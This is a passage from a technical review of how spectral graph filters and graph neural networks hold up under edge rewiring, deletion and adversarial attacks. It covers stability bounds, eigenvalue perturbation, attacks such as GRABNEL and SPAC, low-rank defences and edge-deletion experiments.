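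A second rewiring at node u that involves different neighbours raises the row sum at u to 4/d. If it involves four other nodes instead, the bound stays at 2/d. Even a hundred rewirings leave ‖E‖₂ at 2/d if no two of them share a node. This is because the norm measures the change for the worst input, which can be concentrated on one rewired group of four nodes, where the other 99 rewirings have no effect.

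The number of rewirings matters when the input is spread over the whole graph. If the filter is L itself and the node data are random and independent, a hundred separate rewirings typically change the output about ten times as much as one does. The advice to spread changes out therefore applies to the worst case, whereas Zhang and colleagues study the expected change for typical node data.

### Rewiring and multilayer GCNs

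The three researchers had published a narrower result a year earlier. *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks under Edge Rewiring* covers only degree-preserving rewiring, but it allows the self-edges that GCNs use. If each self-edge has weight γ, the bound is

‖E‖₂ ≤ max_u 2r_u/√((d_u + γ)(δ_u + γ))

A GCN has γ = 1, so one rewiring in a regular graph gives 2/(d + 1), or 0.4 for d = 4. The earlier bound can be much tighter than the later one because its δ_u is the lowest degree among only the neighbours that u loses or gains, while the later δ_u also includes untouched neighbours. Suppose a degree-40 node has an untouched neighbour of degree 1, and one rewiring replaces one of its degree-40 neighbours with another node of degree 40. Without self-edges, the earlier formula gives 2/40, or 0.05, at this node, and the later one gives 2/√40, or 0.32.

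The earlier paper also extends the result from filters to a GCN with several layers. The outputs of a layer can differ for two reasons. The layer uses a changed matrix, which adds a difference of at most ‖E‖₂ times the length of its input. It also receives vectors that already differ because of the previous layers. The GCN matrix cannot enlarge that difference, since its norm is 1, and neither can the nonlinearity, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The learned weights can enlarge both differences. Over L layers, these contributions add up to

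‖X_L − X_L,p‖ ≤ √f × L × ‖E‖₂ × ‖W_1‖₂ × … × ‖W_L‖₂

where X_L and X_L,p are the final vectors of all nodes before and after the perturbation, W_1 to W_L are the weight matrices and f is the number of features per node. The formula assumes that each feature, taken over all nodes, has length 1. The distance on the left is the square root of the sum of squared differences.

The same reasoning bounds the length of the output by √f times the product of the weight norms. The bound on the output's change is therefore L‖E‖₂ times the bound on its length. For a two-layer GCN and one rewiring in a regular graph, L‖E‖₂ is 0.8 at degree 4 and 0.10 at degree 40. Large learned weights raise the bound on the change even when the graph stays the same, so degree alone cannot determine how stable a trained model is.

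The multilayer inequality holds for any edge perturbation, and only the formula for ‖E‖₂ assumes rewiring. The later Laplacian bound cannot simply replace that formula, because a GCN's self-edges have weights of 1/(d_u + 1), which also change with degree.

### How loose the bound is

*Interpretable Stability Bounds for Spectral Graph Filters* tests each step of the derivation on generated graphs with 100 nodes. The table lists the six types of graph.

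| Graph type | How it is built | Mean degree | Standard deviation of degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Random edges, with degree 3 at every node | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| Watts–Strogatz | A ring of nodes joined to near neighbours, with a tenth of the edges redirected | 4.00 | 0.61 |
| Nearest-neighbour | Random points in a square, each joined to the closest others | 3.76 | 0.89 |
| Erdős–Rényi | Every possible edge has the same probability | 4.67 | 2.03 |
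| Assortative | Erdős–Rényi graphs rewired so that nodes of similar degree are joined | 4.64 | 2.04 |
| Barabási–Albert | New nodes tend to join nodes that already have many edges | 5.82 | 4.71 |

The researchers used the filter 1/(1 + λ) to remove noise from data that varied smoothly over the graph. They changed 10 per cent of the edges in six ways and repeated each experiment 100 times. Four of the methods were random: deletion, addition, an equal mix of the two, and degree-preserving rewiring. A fifth, PGD, searched for edges whose change would most damage the filter's output. The last, Robust, picked edges one at a time to keep the largest row sum as small as possible.

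Replacing ‖E‖₂ with the largest row sum distorted comparisons between perturbations only slightly, as the two had a correlation of 0.90. The step from the filter to ‖E‖₂ was looser. In every experiment, ‖E‖₂ was at least 1.5 times the largest possible change in the filter's output. The proof of this step treats the filter as if it left every pattern at full strength, although the filter damps all patterns that vary across edges.

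The degree-based bound on the row sum worked best for rewiring, where the part for remaining edges is zero. That part was the loosest in the other experiments, and the overall bound performed worst on Barabási–Albert graphs. The bound can be far too large at a hub. Suppose a node has 100 neighbours, one of which has degree 2 and gains an edge, while the others have higher degrees that stay the same. The hub's true row sum is 0.013, because only one of its weights changes, and only slightly. But α_u is 1/2 and δ_u is 2, so the bound is 7.1, as if all 100 edges had changed as much as the worst possible one. ‖E‖₂ can never exceed 2, because the eigenvalues of both Laplacians lie between 0 and 2.

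Kenlay repeated the experiments with graphs of proteins and enzymes and with generated graphs that have three communities. Even with outliers omitted, the charts' axes extend to about 7 for the ratio of the bound to the true row sum and about 25 for its ratio to ‖E‖₂. These ratios exclude every run in which a node's degree at least doubled, because the bound does not apply to those runs. Such runs were more common in graphs with very unequal degrees.

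The experiments support the two conclusions about degree and spread better than they support the size of the bound. PGD changed the output most, and in Barabási–Albert graphs its changes tended to involve low-degree nodes, while Robust chose edges at high-degree nodes. In regular graphs, where every node has the same degree, PGD tended to add edges next to each other, while Robust spread its changes out. Robust was designed to keep the row sums small, so its small values of ‖E‖₂ are expected. Its effect on the output is more informative. Robust changed the output least in the generated graphs with unequal degrees, but not in those with nearly equal degrees, where there are few high-degree nodes to choose.

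An earlier experiment in Kenlay's thesis separately examined the effect of where edges are removed. Kenlay removed 5 per cent of the edges from graphs with 500 nodes, all from the neighbourhood of one random node. The median ‖E‖₂ fell as the neighbourhood grew. The effect was stronger in sensor networks, whose most distant nodes were 18 to 24 steps apart, than in Barabási–Albert graphs, whose most distant nodes were 5 or 6 steps apart. These results concern the matrix and don't show how a model's accuracy changes.

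### Why a large bound does not prove a large change

A small upper bound guarantees that the output changes little, but when the bound is large, the output may change a lot or not at all. Ranking edges by their bounds therefore does not necessarily rank them by the damage they do.

If every node in a regular graph has the same input value, the normalised Laplacian maps the input to zero before and after any degree-preserving rewiring. The filter 1/(1 + λ) therefore gives the same output, although the bound for one rewiring at degree 4 is 0.5. More generally, if rewiring a regular graph replaces one of a node's neighbours with another that has identical data, the sum that a GCN layer computes at that node does not change. The bound does not reflect this because it includes the two neighbours' degrees but not their data.

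Showing that a change is large requires a lower bound or an example. The rewiring paper notes that ‖E‖₂ is at least as large as the largest entry of E, so deleting an edge between two degree-2 nodes in a GCN gives a norm of at least 1/3. The matrix therefore changes substantially, and some input would change the output of a purely linear layer by that much, but the nodes' actual data might not, and the predictions might stay the same.

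### Attacks on graph classifiers

Attack algorithms can supply such examples. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation* (Wan, Kenlay and colleagues, 2021) introduces GRABNEL, which attacks models that assign one class to a whole graph. GRABNEL has access only to the class probabilities that the attacked model returns. It fits a simple statistical model to the results of its previous attempts, uses this to choose promising edge changes, and keeps the most damaging one before looking for the next.

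On PROTEINS, a dataset of protein graphs, GRABNEL lowered a GCN's accuracy from 72 to 11 per cent. On COLLAB, which contains networks of scientific collaborators, accuracy fell from 80 to 35 per cent. The budget was large, allowing changes to 0.03n² pairs of nodes in a graph with n nodes, or 48 pairs in a graph of 40 nodes. Random search within the same budget lowered accuracy on PROTEINS to 19 per cent.

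Wan and colleagues then found two patterns in the successful attacks that match the bound. The changed edges often shared a node or lay close together. Some models were also vulnerable to changes at low-degree nodes, most clearly in a test on fake news. Each graph in the test represented a Twitter discussion, with accounts as nodes and replies or retweets as edges. GRABNEL could add accounts, up to 5 per cent of the existing number, and connect them to the discussion. This made the detector about a third less effective. The added accounts almost never connected to the author of the original tweet, who is at the centre of the graph.

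This agreement is suggestive, but the analysis is qualitative and Kenlay worked on both the bound and the attack. A discussion has only one original author, so randomly placed accounts would also rarely connect to that person. Wan and colleagues further support clustering by noting that GRABNEL did just as well on PROTEINS when it could add edges only between nodes at most two steps apart. But that rule limits how far apart the two ends of a new edge can be, not how far apart the changed edges are from each other.

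The attacks also had a pattern that the degree bound does not describe. Against a GCN on IMDB-M, a set of networks of film actors, they tended to merge communities or delete edges inside them. Against GIN they tended to add edges within communities and delete those between them, so the same structural change can evidently help one model and harm another.

Wan and colleagues caution that a change at a high-degree node is likely to reach more nodes, and that a graph classifier combines the vectors of all nodes before it predicts a class. Suppose a new node joins a hub, which then has 99 neighbours of degree 1. In a GCN with all weights equal to 1 and no nonlinearity, the first layer adds only 0.07 of the new node's value to the hub. The second layer passes 0.07 of that amount to each of the other 98 neighbours. These small changes add up to about half of the new node's value. An edge at a hub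 can therefore have a much larger effect on a classifier that adds up all the node vectors than on any single node.

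## How added and removed edges change the spectrum

The degree bound measures a perturbation by a single number, the norm of the change in the graph's matrix. But a filter multiplies each eigenvector component of a signal by its own factor, so the effect of a perturbation also depends on which components it affects. Adding or removing an edge can change the eigenvalues, which changes the factors, and can rotate the eigenvectors.

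### How one edge moves an eigenvalue

Let u_k be the eigenvector of the Laplacian L with eigenvalue λ_k, scaled to length 1, and let u_k(i) be its value at node i. Adding an edge between nodes i and j raises λ_k by about

(u_k(i) − u_k(j))²

To derive this, write the new Laplacian as L + E. The matrix E has 1 in the diagonal entries for i and j, −1 in the two entries for the pair, and 0 elsewhere, so xᵀEx = (x_i − x_j)² for any vector x. Suppose the eigenvalue changes by m and the eigenvector by w. Then

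(L + E)(u_k + w) = (λ_k + m)(u_k + w)

If we treat E, m and w as small, we can drop every product of two of them. Subtracting Lu_k = λ_k u_k then leaves Eu_k + Lw = m u_k + λ_k w. Multiplying from the left by u_kᵀ cancels the two terms with w, because u_kᵀL = λ_k u_kᵀ. This gives m = u_kᵀEu_k, which is the squared difference above. Deleting an edge gives the same amount with a minus sign.

Adding or removing an edge therefore changes an eigenvalue most when the corresponding eigenvector has very different values at the edge's two ends. In the two-triangle graph, the eigenvector for the algebraic connectivity is 0.465 at the outer nodes of one triangle and 0.261 at its joining node, and the other triangle has the same values negated. The table compares the rule with the exact result for three changes.

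| Change | Estimate from the rule | Actual algebraic connectivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.438 |
| Add edge 1–5, between outer nodes of the two triangles | 0.438 + 0.929² = 1.30 | 1.00 |
| Delete edge 1–2, between outer nodes of one triangle | 0.438 − 0² = 0.438 | 0.438 |
| Delete edge 3–4, the bridge | 0.438 − 0.522² = 0.17 | 0 |

Two of the estimates are too high because the rule keeps the old eigenvector. The algebraic connectivity is the smallest value of xᵀLx among vectors of length 1 whose entries sum to zero. The old eigenvector is still one of these vectors after the change and gives exactly the rule's estimate, but another vector may give a smaller value. The rule can therefore overestimate the algebraic connectivity but never underestimate it.

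Deleting edge 1–2 does change another part of the spectrum. Three eigenvalues equal 3, and the deletion lowers one of them to 1. Its eigenvector is positive at node 1, negative at node 2 and zero elsewhere. The eigenvalues of L add up to the sum of the degrees, so adding any edge raises their total by 2 and deleting any edge lowers it by 2. The choice of edge affects only how this change is distributed among the eigenvalues.

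The normalised Laplacian behaves differently because a new edge also changes two degrees. If μ is one of its eigenvalues and v is the matching eigenvector with each entry divided by the square root of the node's degree, adding an edge changes μ by about

(v(i) − v(j))² − μ(v(i)² + v(j)²)

The second part can outweigh the first, so adding an edge can lower an eigenvalue of the normalised Laplacian and deleting one can raise it. For example, deleting edge 1–2 raises the second-smallest eigenvalue from 0.205 to 0.263, but the algebraic connectivity, which is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the unnormalised Laplacian, stays at 0.438. An edge's effect on the spectrum therefore depends on the choice of matrix.

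### Gaps between eigenvalues

No eigenvalue can move by more than ‖E‖₂, a result known as Weyl's inequality. Eigenvectors have no such limit, because their movement also depends on the gap between λ_k and the nearest other eigenvalue. By the Davis–Kahan theorem, the angle θ between the old and the new eigenvector satisfies

sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖₂ / gap

When two eigenvalues are equal, any mixture of their two eigenvectors is also an eigenvector, so a tiny perturbation can select a completely different pair. For example, if a 2×2 matrix has 1 and 1 + gap on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, changing the two zeros to 0.05 rotates the eigenvectors by 3 degrees when the gap is 1 and by 42 degrees when the gap is 0.01. Neither eigenvalue moves by more than 0.05 in either case.

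The theorem's upper limit is usually too high to be useful for a single edge in a small graph. Adding one edge gives ‖E‖₂ = 2, so the right-hand side is below 1 only when the gap is larger than 4. No gap in the two-triangle graph is that large, yet adding edge 1–5 rotates the eigenvector for the algebraic connectivity by only 17 degrees.

### Filters that vary smoothly with the eigenvalue

Small gaps need not make a filter unstable. Let h(λ) be the factor by which the filter multiplies the pattern with eigenvalue λ. If two patterns rotate by an angle θ within the plane they span, the filter changes by |h(λ₁) − h(λ₂)| sin θ. Suppose h is Lipschitz with constant C, meaning that

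|h(a) − h(b)| ≤ C|a − b|

for all a and b. The difference between the two factors is then at most C times the gap, while sin θ is at most 2‖E‖₂ divided by the gap. The gap cancels, and the rotation changes the filter by at most 2C‖E‖₂. Eigenvectors with nearly equal eigenvalues may rotate a long way, but a smooth filter treats them almost identically, so the rotation hardly matters.

Gama, Bruna and Ribeiro (2019) proved in *Stability Properties of Graph Neural Networks* that Lipschitz filters are stable in this sense on graphs of any size. Levie, Isufi and Kutyniok (2019) proved a similar result for another class of smooth filters in *On the Transferability of Spectral Graph Filters*. They describe the belief that spectral filters are unstable as a common misconception, which their result counters.

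Gama and his co-authors warn that their result can mislead, because it measures the perturbation without reference to the size of the graph's matrix. A change of norm 1 is large for a sparse graph with light edges and negligible for a dense one with heavy edges. They therefore also study relative perturbations, which Gao, Prorok and Isufi (2023), in *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Representational Capacity in Graph Neural Networks*, write as

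S_p = S + ES + SE

where S is the original matrix, S_p the perturbed one and E a symmetric matrix whose norm ε measures the perturbation. If every edge weight grows by 2 per cent, so does every eigenvalue. An eigenvalue of 0.4 moves by 0.008, but an eigenvalue of 10 moves by 0.2. To stay stable, a filter may be steep at small eigenvalues but must flatten out at large ones. The integral Lipschitz condition states this requirement as

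|λ h′(λ)| ≤ C

where h′ is the slope of h. The low-pass filter 1/(1 + λ) meets the condition with C = 1/4.

A filter that meets the condition is nearly flat at large eigenvalues, so it cannot tell two neighbouring high-frequency patterns apart. *Stability of Graph Neural Networks to Relative Perturbations* (2019) shows that separating them requires a sharp transition, which breaks the condition. A linear filter therefore cannot both be stable and separate these patterns. A GNN can partly avoid this limitation because the nonlinearity between layers moves some of the high-frequency information to lower frequencies, where the next filter can be steep.

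The theorem of Gao and colleagues bounds the change in a filter's output by 2√n × C × ε times the length of the input, plus terms of order ε². On a graph as large as Cora, 2√n is 104, so the theorem shows that the change is proportional to ε but gives a poor estimate of its size. Removing an edge is also often too large a change for the ε² terms to be negligible. In the two-triangle graph, deleting the bridge lowers u_kᵀLu_k by 0.272 for the pattern with eigenvalue 0.438. A relative perturbation of size ε can lower it by at most 2 × 0.438 × ε, so ε is at least 0.31. The same drop for a pattern with eigenvalue 4.56 would require an ε of only 0.03.

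### Many rewirings that preserve communities

All these bounds grow with the norm of the perturbation, so they say little when many edges change. Nguyen, He and Wai (2021), in *On the Stability of Low Pass Graph Filter*, looked for conditions under which a filter stays stable anyway. Their bound applies to low-pass filters and compares only the smooth patterns of the two graphs. For a filter whose largest factor is 1, it is

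‖g(S) − g(S_p)‖₂ ≤ 2η + C‖Λ − Λ_p‖₂ + 2‖V − V_p‖₂

Here Λ and V hold the k smallest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors, and η is the largest factor that the filter applies to any other eigenvector. Both graphs must have their k smallest eigenvalues below a common cut-off and the rest above it. The paper's definition of η includes the cut-off point on both sides, so η could never be below 1, but the proof needs only the filter's values at actual eigenvalues.

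A graph with k well-separated communities typically has k small eigenvalues, whose eigenvectors are nearly constant within each community. The bound is therefore small, however many edges change, if the filter removes most of the sharp patterns and the perturbation leaves the communities intact.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that the smooth patterns of the original and perturbed graphs converge as the number of nodes, n, grows, if both graphs come from the same stochastic block model with the same probabilities. In this random graph model, the probability of an edge depends only on the communities of its two ends. They also assume communities of equal size, more edges inside communities than between them, and a mean degree that grows with log n.

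Nguyen and colleagues simulated graphs with 200 to 2,000 nodes in two communities and rewired 10, 50 or 90 per cent of the edges. On average, they replaced each edge deleted inside a community with another inside the same community, and each edge deleted between communities with another between communities. The distance between the original and the perturbed low-pass filter shrank towards zero as the graphs grew, even with 90 per cent of the edges rewired. For a high-pass filter, the distance rose to about 100,000. That figure exaggerates the contrast, because they did not divide by the size of the output, and the high-pass filter, exp(L/log n), where L is the graph's matrix and n is the number of nodes, multiplies some inputs by more than 5,000 at the densities they used.

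With the normalised Laplacian, both filters became more stable as the graphs grew. The low-pass bound cannot explain this, because the third-smallest eigenvalue approaches 1 or more in these graphs. The low-pass filter exp(−λ) still multiplies a pattern with eigenvalue 1 by 0.37, so the term 2η alone can be as large as 0.74. Nguyen and colleagues suggest instead that the two normalised matrices converge, in which case even a high-pass filter is stable.

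Low-pass filters had the same advantage in a network of emails between 1,005 researchers in 42 departments. By design, all these experiments kept the number of edges within and between communities the same. They show that a low-pass filter tolerates many changes of this kind, but they do not measure how quickly it loses stability when rewiring merges or splits communities. In the two-triangle graph, adding edge 1–5 more than doubles the algebraic connectivity, which suggests that a single edge can be enough to cause this loss.

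### Attacks that maximise spectral change

If a filter works on the spectrum, an attacker might try to change the spectrum as much as possible. Lin, Blaser and Wang (2021), in *Graph Structural Attack by Perturbing Spectral Distance*, built such an attack and called it SPAC. They sort the eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian before and after the perturbation and define the spectral distance as

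√( Σ_k (λ_k − λ′_k)² )

SPAC needs only the edges of the graph, not the labels or the model. It first lets each possible change take any value between 0 and 1 and follows the gradient of the spectral distance for 100 steps to increase that distance. It then treats the resulting values as probabilities and samples edge changes from them. The gradient comes from the general form of the first-order rule. Because the rule works only when the eigenvalues are distinct, Lin and colleagues add a little random noise to the matrix to break ties. A faster version tracks only the 128 smallest and 64 largest eigenvalues and uses the first-order rule to update them between exact calculations. On Cora, it took 75 seconds instead of 213.

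They attacked a two-layer GCN on Cora, Citeseer, Polblogs and Blogcatalog, a social network of bloggers, and measured errors on 1,000 test nodes. Every attack could change 5 per cent of the edges. The table gives misclassification rates in the evasion setting. DICE uses the class labels to delete edges within classes and add edges between them. PGD-CE maximises the model's loss on the test nodes, and SPAC-CE maximises a combination of that loss and the spectral distance.

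| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Polblogs | Blogcatalog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4% | 29.5% | 12.8% | 27.6% |
| Random | 18.9% | 30.1% | 15.3% | 28.0% |
| DICE | 20.5% | 30.8% | 20.2% | 32.9% |
| SPAC | 22.0% | 31.4% | 21.2% | 35.4% |
| PGD-CE | 23.7% | 34.9% | 16.7% | 44.1% |
| SPAC-CE | 25.5% | 35.2% | 18.8% | 45.8% |

SPAC did more damage than random changes on every graph, although the difference on Citeseer was little more than a percentage point. It also did slightly more damage than DICE, even though DICE uses the labels. Attacks that used the model's loss did more damage than SPAC on three of the four graphs. Adding the spectral distance to five existing attacks, some of them poisoning attacks, raised the error rate in 18 of 20 cases across four graphs, typically by one or two points. The paper doesn't report standard deviations for these rates, so some of the smaller increases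 may be noise.

The damage may come from edges between classes rather than from the spectral distance. When Lin and colleagues compared SPAC-CE with PGD-CE on Cora at a budget of 40 per cent, SPAC-CE added more edges between classes and removed fewer of them. Such edges can mislead a GCN regardless of their effect on the eigenvalues, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

### Low-rank defences

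In *All You Need Is Low (Rank)*, Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues (2020) compared the singular value decomposition of the adjacency matrix A before and after the Nettack attack. This decomposition splits a matrix into a sum of simple components and ranks them by strength. For a symmetric matrix such as A, the strengths are the absolute values of its eigenvalues. The strong components changed little, and the difference was mostly in the weak ones. The researchers call the weak components high-rank because they come late in the ranking.

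Their explanation is that Nettack changes only a few edges, all close to one node. In their experiments, a target of degree d receives d + 2 changes. These changes form a star around the target, and the star's strongest component has strength √(d + 2), which is 3 for a target of degree 7. If a defender keeps only components stronger than 3, the attack should mostly disappear. Attacks on high-degree targets are harder to remove, but fewer than 1 per cent of the nodes in Citeseer have a degree above 20.

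The argument is a heuristic, because the defender ranks the components of the perturbed matrix and cannot rank the attack separately, so a false edge that overlaps with a strong component can remain in the approximated graph. Still, retraining a GCN on that graph lowered Nettack's success rate on Citeseer from 98 to 36 per cent. Fang, Liu and colleagues later tested this SVD defence on nodes of different degree.

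An attacker who expects this defence can avoid it. Entezari and colleagues designed LowBlow, a version of Nettack that changes the strong components instead, and it also misled their defended models. They point out that LowBlow visibly alters the degree distribution and that forcing it to preserve the distribution turns it back into an attack on weak components, but a defender who does not check the degrees remains exposed. *GARNET* (2022) reports that, under LowBlow on Cora, earlier low-rank defences were less accurate than an undefended model. On heterophilous graphs, these defences lowered accuracy even under ordinary attacks, partly because their low-rank approximation contains negative edge weights.

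A low-rank approximation keeps the strongest components of a matrix, which are not necessarily the smoothest patterns. For the normalised adjacency matrix, a pattern with Laplacian eigenvalue λ has strength |1 − λ|, so the weakest components are in the middle of the spectrum, near λ = 1, and the approximation can keep patterns at both ends. This correspondence is only rough for the plain adjacency matrix, which Entezari and colleagues used. Even so, it makes their finding hard to reconcile with *Robust Mid-Pass Filtering Graph Convolutional Networks* (2023), which argues that filters that preserve the middle of the spectrum resist attacks better than low-pass or high-pass ones.

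### Why some low-frequency patterns are vulnerable

Chang, Rong and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Low-Pass Filters are Robust in Graph Convolutional Networks*, challenge the general assumption that smooth patterns are safe. They apply the first-order rule for the normalised matrix to a smooth pattern b and a sharp pattern a. Near the two ends of the spectrum, changing the edge between i and j moves the smooth pattern's eigenvalue less than the sharp one's if

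(v_a(i) + v_a(j))² > (v_b(i) − v_b(j))²

The right-hand side is small when the smooth pattern has similar values at both nodes, as it does inside a community. It is large when the nodes lie in different communities, so an edge between them can move the smooth pattern's eigenvalue more. Chang and colleagues also derive a "robust interval", a range in which a low-frequency eigenvalue moves less than the high-frequency ones when a given edge is added or removed.

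The proof assumes that the eigenvectors form an orthonormal set without negative entries. Taken literally, this is impossible for any graph with edges. Two vectors without negative entries are orthogonal only if no node has a non-zero entry in both, so each of the n eigenvectors would be non-zero at a single node and the matrix would be diagonal. The paper's numerical check is therefore better evidence than the theorem. On five graphs, the check used the lowest quarter of the frequencies and changed one edge at each of 40 target nodes. On average, only about 40 per cent of these frequencies fell inside the robust interval.

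They then used the idea in a defence called GCN-LFR. During training, a second network shares the GCN's weights but receives only low-frequency patterns, and it learns how strongly to use each one. The most informative comparison is with a version in which the patterns' eigenvalues fix these strengths. The table gives accuracy on Cora and Citeseer before and after a poisoning attack on the whole graph.

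| Model | Cora, clean | Cora, attacked | Citeseer, clean | Citeseer, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended GCN | 83.0% | 77.1% | 72.0% | 65.4% |
| Fixed low-frequency patterns | 77.9% | 72.6% | 68.3% | 63.4% |
| Learned low-frequency patterns | 82.4% | 79.1% | 70.6% | 67.0% |

On Cora, the fixed version lost 0.6 points less accuracy to the attack than the undefended GCN, and on Citeseer it lost 1.7 points less. But it started so much lower that it was still less accurate after the attack, as it was on the other three graphs. Using only smooth patterns discards information that the classifier needs. Learning the patterns' strengths recovered most of what was lost, although the exact gains are uncertain. On Amazon Photo, a network of products that customers buy together, GCN-LFR scores higher in this table under attack (94.3 per cent) than on the clean graph (92.8 per cent). Another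 table in the paper gives 88.7 per cent under a global attack.

### Spectral change as a predictor of lost accuracy

The number of changed edges is by itself a poor predictor of the error rate. In the poisoning experiments by Lin and colleagues, every attack had the same budget of 5 per cent, but the error rate on Cora ranged from 19 per cent for random changes to 49 per cent for the strongest attack. Spectral distance accounts for a small part of this range. SPAC, which tries to maximize this distance, reached only 22 per cent, while Metattack's strongest version reached 43 per cent without using the spectrum.

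Gany and colleagues' attack on Cora is consistent with this, since by Weyl's inequality its low matrix norm also limited how far any eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix could move. To compare the two predictors properly, researchers would need to generate many perturbations with different budgets, measure the spectral distance of each, and check which predictor better tracks the loss of accuracy. Lin and colleagues instead compare attacks with each other.

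We should also expect spectral distance to fail in some cases because it ignores the eigenvectors. Suppose nodes 1 and 5 of the two-triangle graph swap all their edges. This changes eight edges, but the graph keeps the same shape, so every eigenvalue stays the same and the spectral distance is zero. Yet in the one-layer GCN example, the outputs of nodes 1 and 5 switch sign, and the model misclassifies both. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their attack does not control the eigenvectors and suggest adding them.

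Spectral distance can also wrongly rank the effects of changing single edges. Deleting edge 1–2 gives a spectral distance of 0.37 and changes the output of that GCN by 9 per cent. Adding edge 1–5 gives a slightly smaller distance, 0.33, but changes the output by 29 per cent, because it brings data from the other class to two nodes. Neither edit changes any of the GCN's predictions.

Scores for individual edges can include some of this missing information. In *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses*, Wang (2025) trains a GNN, links each node to the nodes with the most similar embeddings, and compares the Laplacian of this new graph with that of the original. The comparison yields eigenvectors that vary much more sharply across the original edges than across the new ones. To score an edge, Wang takes the squared difference between its two ends in each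 of these eigenvectors, weights it by the eigenvalue, and sums the results. The squared differences have the same form as in the first-order rule, but the eigenvectors now depend on the trained model as well as on the graph.

Wang removed the 20 per cent of edges with the highest scores from Citeseer and trained a GCN on the rest. Accuracy on the clean graph fell from 68.4 to 66.2 per cent. Wang then added edges between nodes of different classes with similar embeddings. The model trained on the full graph remained more accurate with 5 per cent more edges (67.6 against 66.3 per cent) and with 10 per cent more (67.0 against 65.9 per cent). The model trained on the pruned graph was more accurate only at the maximum of 678 added edges, about 15 per cent, where it reached 66.3 against 66.2 per cent, a difference of one node in the 1,000-node test set. Wang reported the best test accuracy over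 all training epochs, which favours chance peaks, and did not compare pruning by score with random pruning. The results therefore do not establish that the highest-scoring edges are the ones that make predictions fragile.

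## Removing edges, detours and disconnected parts

When an edge is deleted, data may still travel between its two ends by another route. A deletion should therefore matter less the more short detours there are. Coşkun, Siegl and colleagues (2025), in *Informed, but Not Always Improved*, deleted increasing shares of the edges from biological networks and from a generated graph. The biological networks were a poor test of this idea because the models hardly used them.

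### Random deletions in biological networks

Coşkun and colleagues tested two published models on classifying tumours by cancer subtype. Each tumour is one graph, and all tumours share the same edges, which come mainly from databases of known interactions between genes or proteins. Only the node data, such as how active each gene is, differ between tumours. The first model, Li24, has a GNN branch and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) branch, an ordinary neural network that receives the node data without the edges. The GNN branch is either a GCN or a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The second, MPK-GNN, learns from several networks at once and also has an MLP branch.

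Deleting random edges barely changed accuracy, even when no edges were left. The one exception was Li24 with a GCN, which lost 1.4 per cent on a dataset covering many types of cancer. Logistic regression, a linear classifier with no access to the graph, was more accurate than both models. The paper that introduced Li24 had reported that it beat an MLP with three hidden layers by more than 5 percentage points. But an MLP with two hidden layers, like the one inside Li24, did about as well as the GAT version. Coşkun and colleagues conclude that the models probably seemed robust because they made little use of the networks.

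### Two clusters of 16 nodes

They therefore generated a graph in which the edges do matter. It has two separate clusters of 16 nodes each, with an edge between every pair of nodes in the same cluster, for 240 edges in all. In each sample, the node values in one cluster come from one distribution, and those in the other come from its mirror image. The model has to identify which cluster is which. The distributions overlap by about 90 per cent, so a single node's value is only weak evidence of which distribution it came from. The models were trained on the perturbed graphs, so this is a poisoning setting.

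Accuracy stayed stable with up to 30 per cent of the edges deleted. At 70 per cent, the GCN was less accurate than an MLP. GATv2, a later version of GAT, was still 2.6 per cent ahead of the MLP at 90 per cent. With no edges left, both models did about as well as the MLP.

Coşkun and colleagues suggest that short paths explain this stability. Their models had three layers, so data could travel three steps, and most nodes in a cluster stayed within that distance of each other. This fits the result at 30 per cent, because two nodes that lose the edge between them have 14 possible detours through a third node, and the chance that all 14 are broken is less than 1 in 10,000.

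The explanation fits less well at higher removal rates. With 70 per cent of edges removed, the GCN had already lost its advantage, even though about four in five pairs within a cluster are still at most two steps apart. At 90 per cent, GATv2 was still ahead, but only 24 edges remain for 32 nodes, so the graph must have broken into at least eight parts. The average path length can stay low in a broken graph because it covers only connected pairs.

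The number of values that each node averages may matter as much as the paths. A node in an intact cluster can average 16 noisy values in one layer. With 30 per cent of the edges removed, it averages about 11.5, which raises the random error by only 18 per cent. With 90 per cent removed, it averages about 2.5, and the error is 2.5 times as large as in the intact cluster. Logistic regression on the average value of each cluster also beat every model without the graph, which suggests that averaging provides much of the benefit. Separating the two explanations would require graphs with similar path lengths but different degrees.

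The other perturbations did more damage, especially to the GCN.

| Perturbation | GCN | GATv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Delete random edges | Below the MLP at 70% of edges | Still ahead at 90% of edges |
| Isolate nodes by deleting all their edges | Below the MLP after 2 nodes | Ahead until 11 of every 16 nodes |
| Move nodes to the other cluster | Below the MLP after 3 nodes | Ahead until 5 of every 16 nodes |
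| Add random edges between the clusters | Stable up to 40% more edges, at chance level from 80% | Much the same, slightly less resilient |

Isolating two nodes in a cluster deletes 29 of its 120 edges, or 24 per cent. The GCN tolerated random deletion of 30 per cent of edges, so the location of the deletions mattered more than their number. The contrast between isolating nodes and deleting edges at random is weaker for GATv2. Isolating 11 of the 16 nodes in a cluster leaves only 10 edges, or 8 per cent, and random deletion had already reduced GATv2's lead to 2.6 per cent when 10 per cent of edges were left.

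False edges reduced accuracy more than missing ones. A GNN without edges can still classify each sample from its node data, as an MLP does. But many edges between the clusters mix the two sets of values until the model cannot tell them apart, and accuracy falls to 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

### The effect of deleting one edge

For some filters, we can calculate exactly how much a detour helps. Take the smoothing filter 1/(1 + γλ), applied to the unnormalised Laplacian. As a matrix, it is

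M = (I + γL)⁻¹

A larger γ makes each node give more weight to distant nodes. In the two-triangle graph, an outer node gives the other triangle 12.5 per cent of its total weight at γ = 1 and 40 per cent at γ = 10.

Let b be the incidence vector of an edge, which is 1 at one end, −1 at the other and 0 elsewhere. The Laplacian is the sum of bbᵀ over all edges, so deleting this edge subtracts bbᵀ from L. If x is the node data and y is the new output, then

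(I + γL − γbbᵀ) y = x

Moving the last term to the right and multiplying by M gives y = Mx + γMb(bᵀy), where bᵀy is the difference between the new outputs at the edge's two ends. Multiplying this equation by bᵀ and solving for bᵀy gives

bᵀy = bᵀMx / (1 − γbᵀMb)

Substituting this back shows that the filter changes by

γMbbᵀM / (1 − γbᵀMb)

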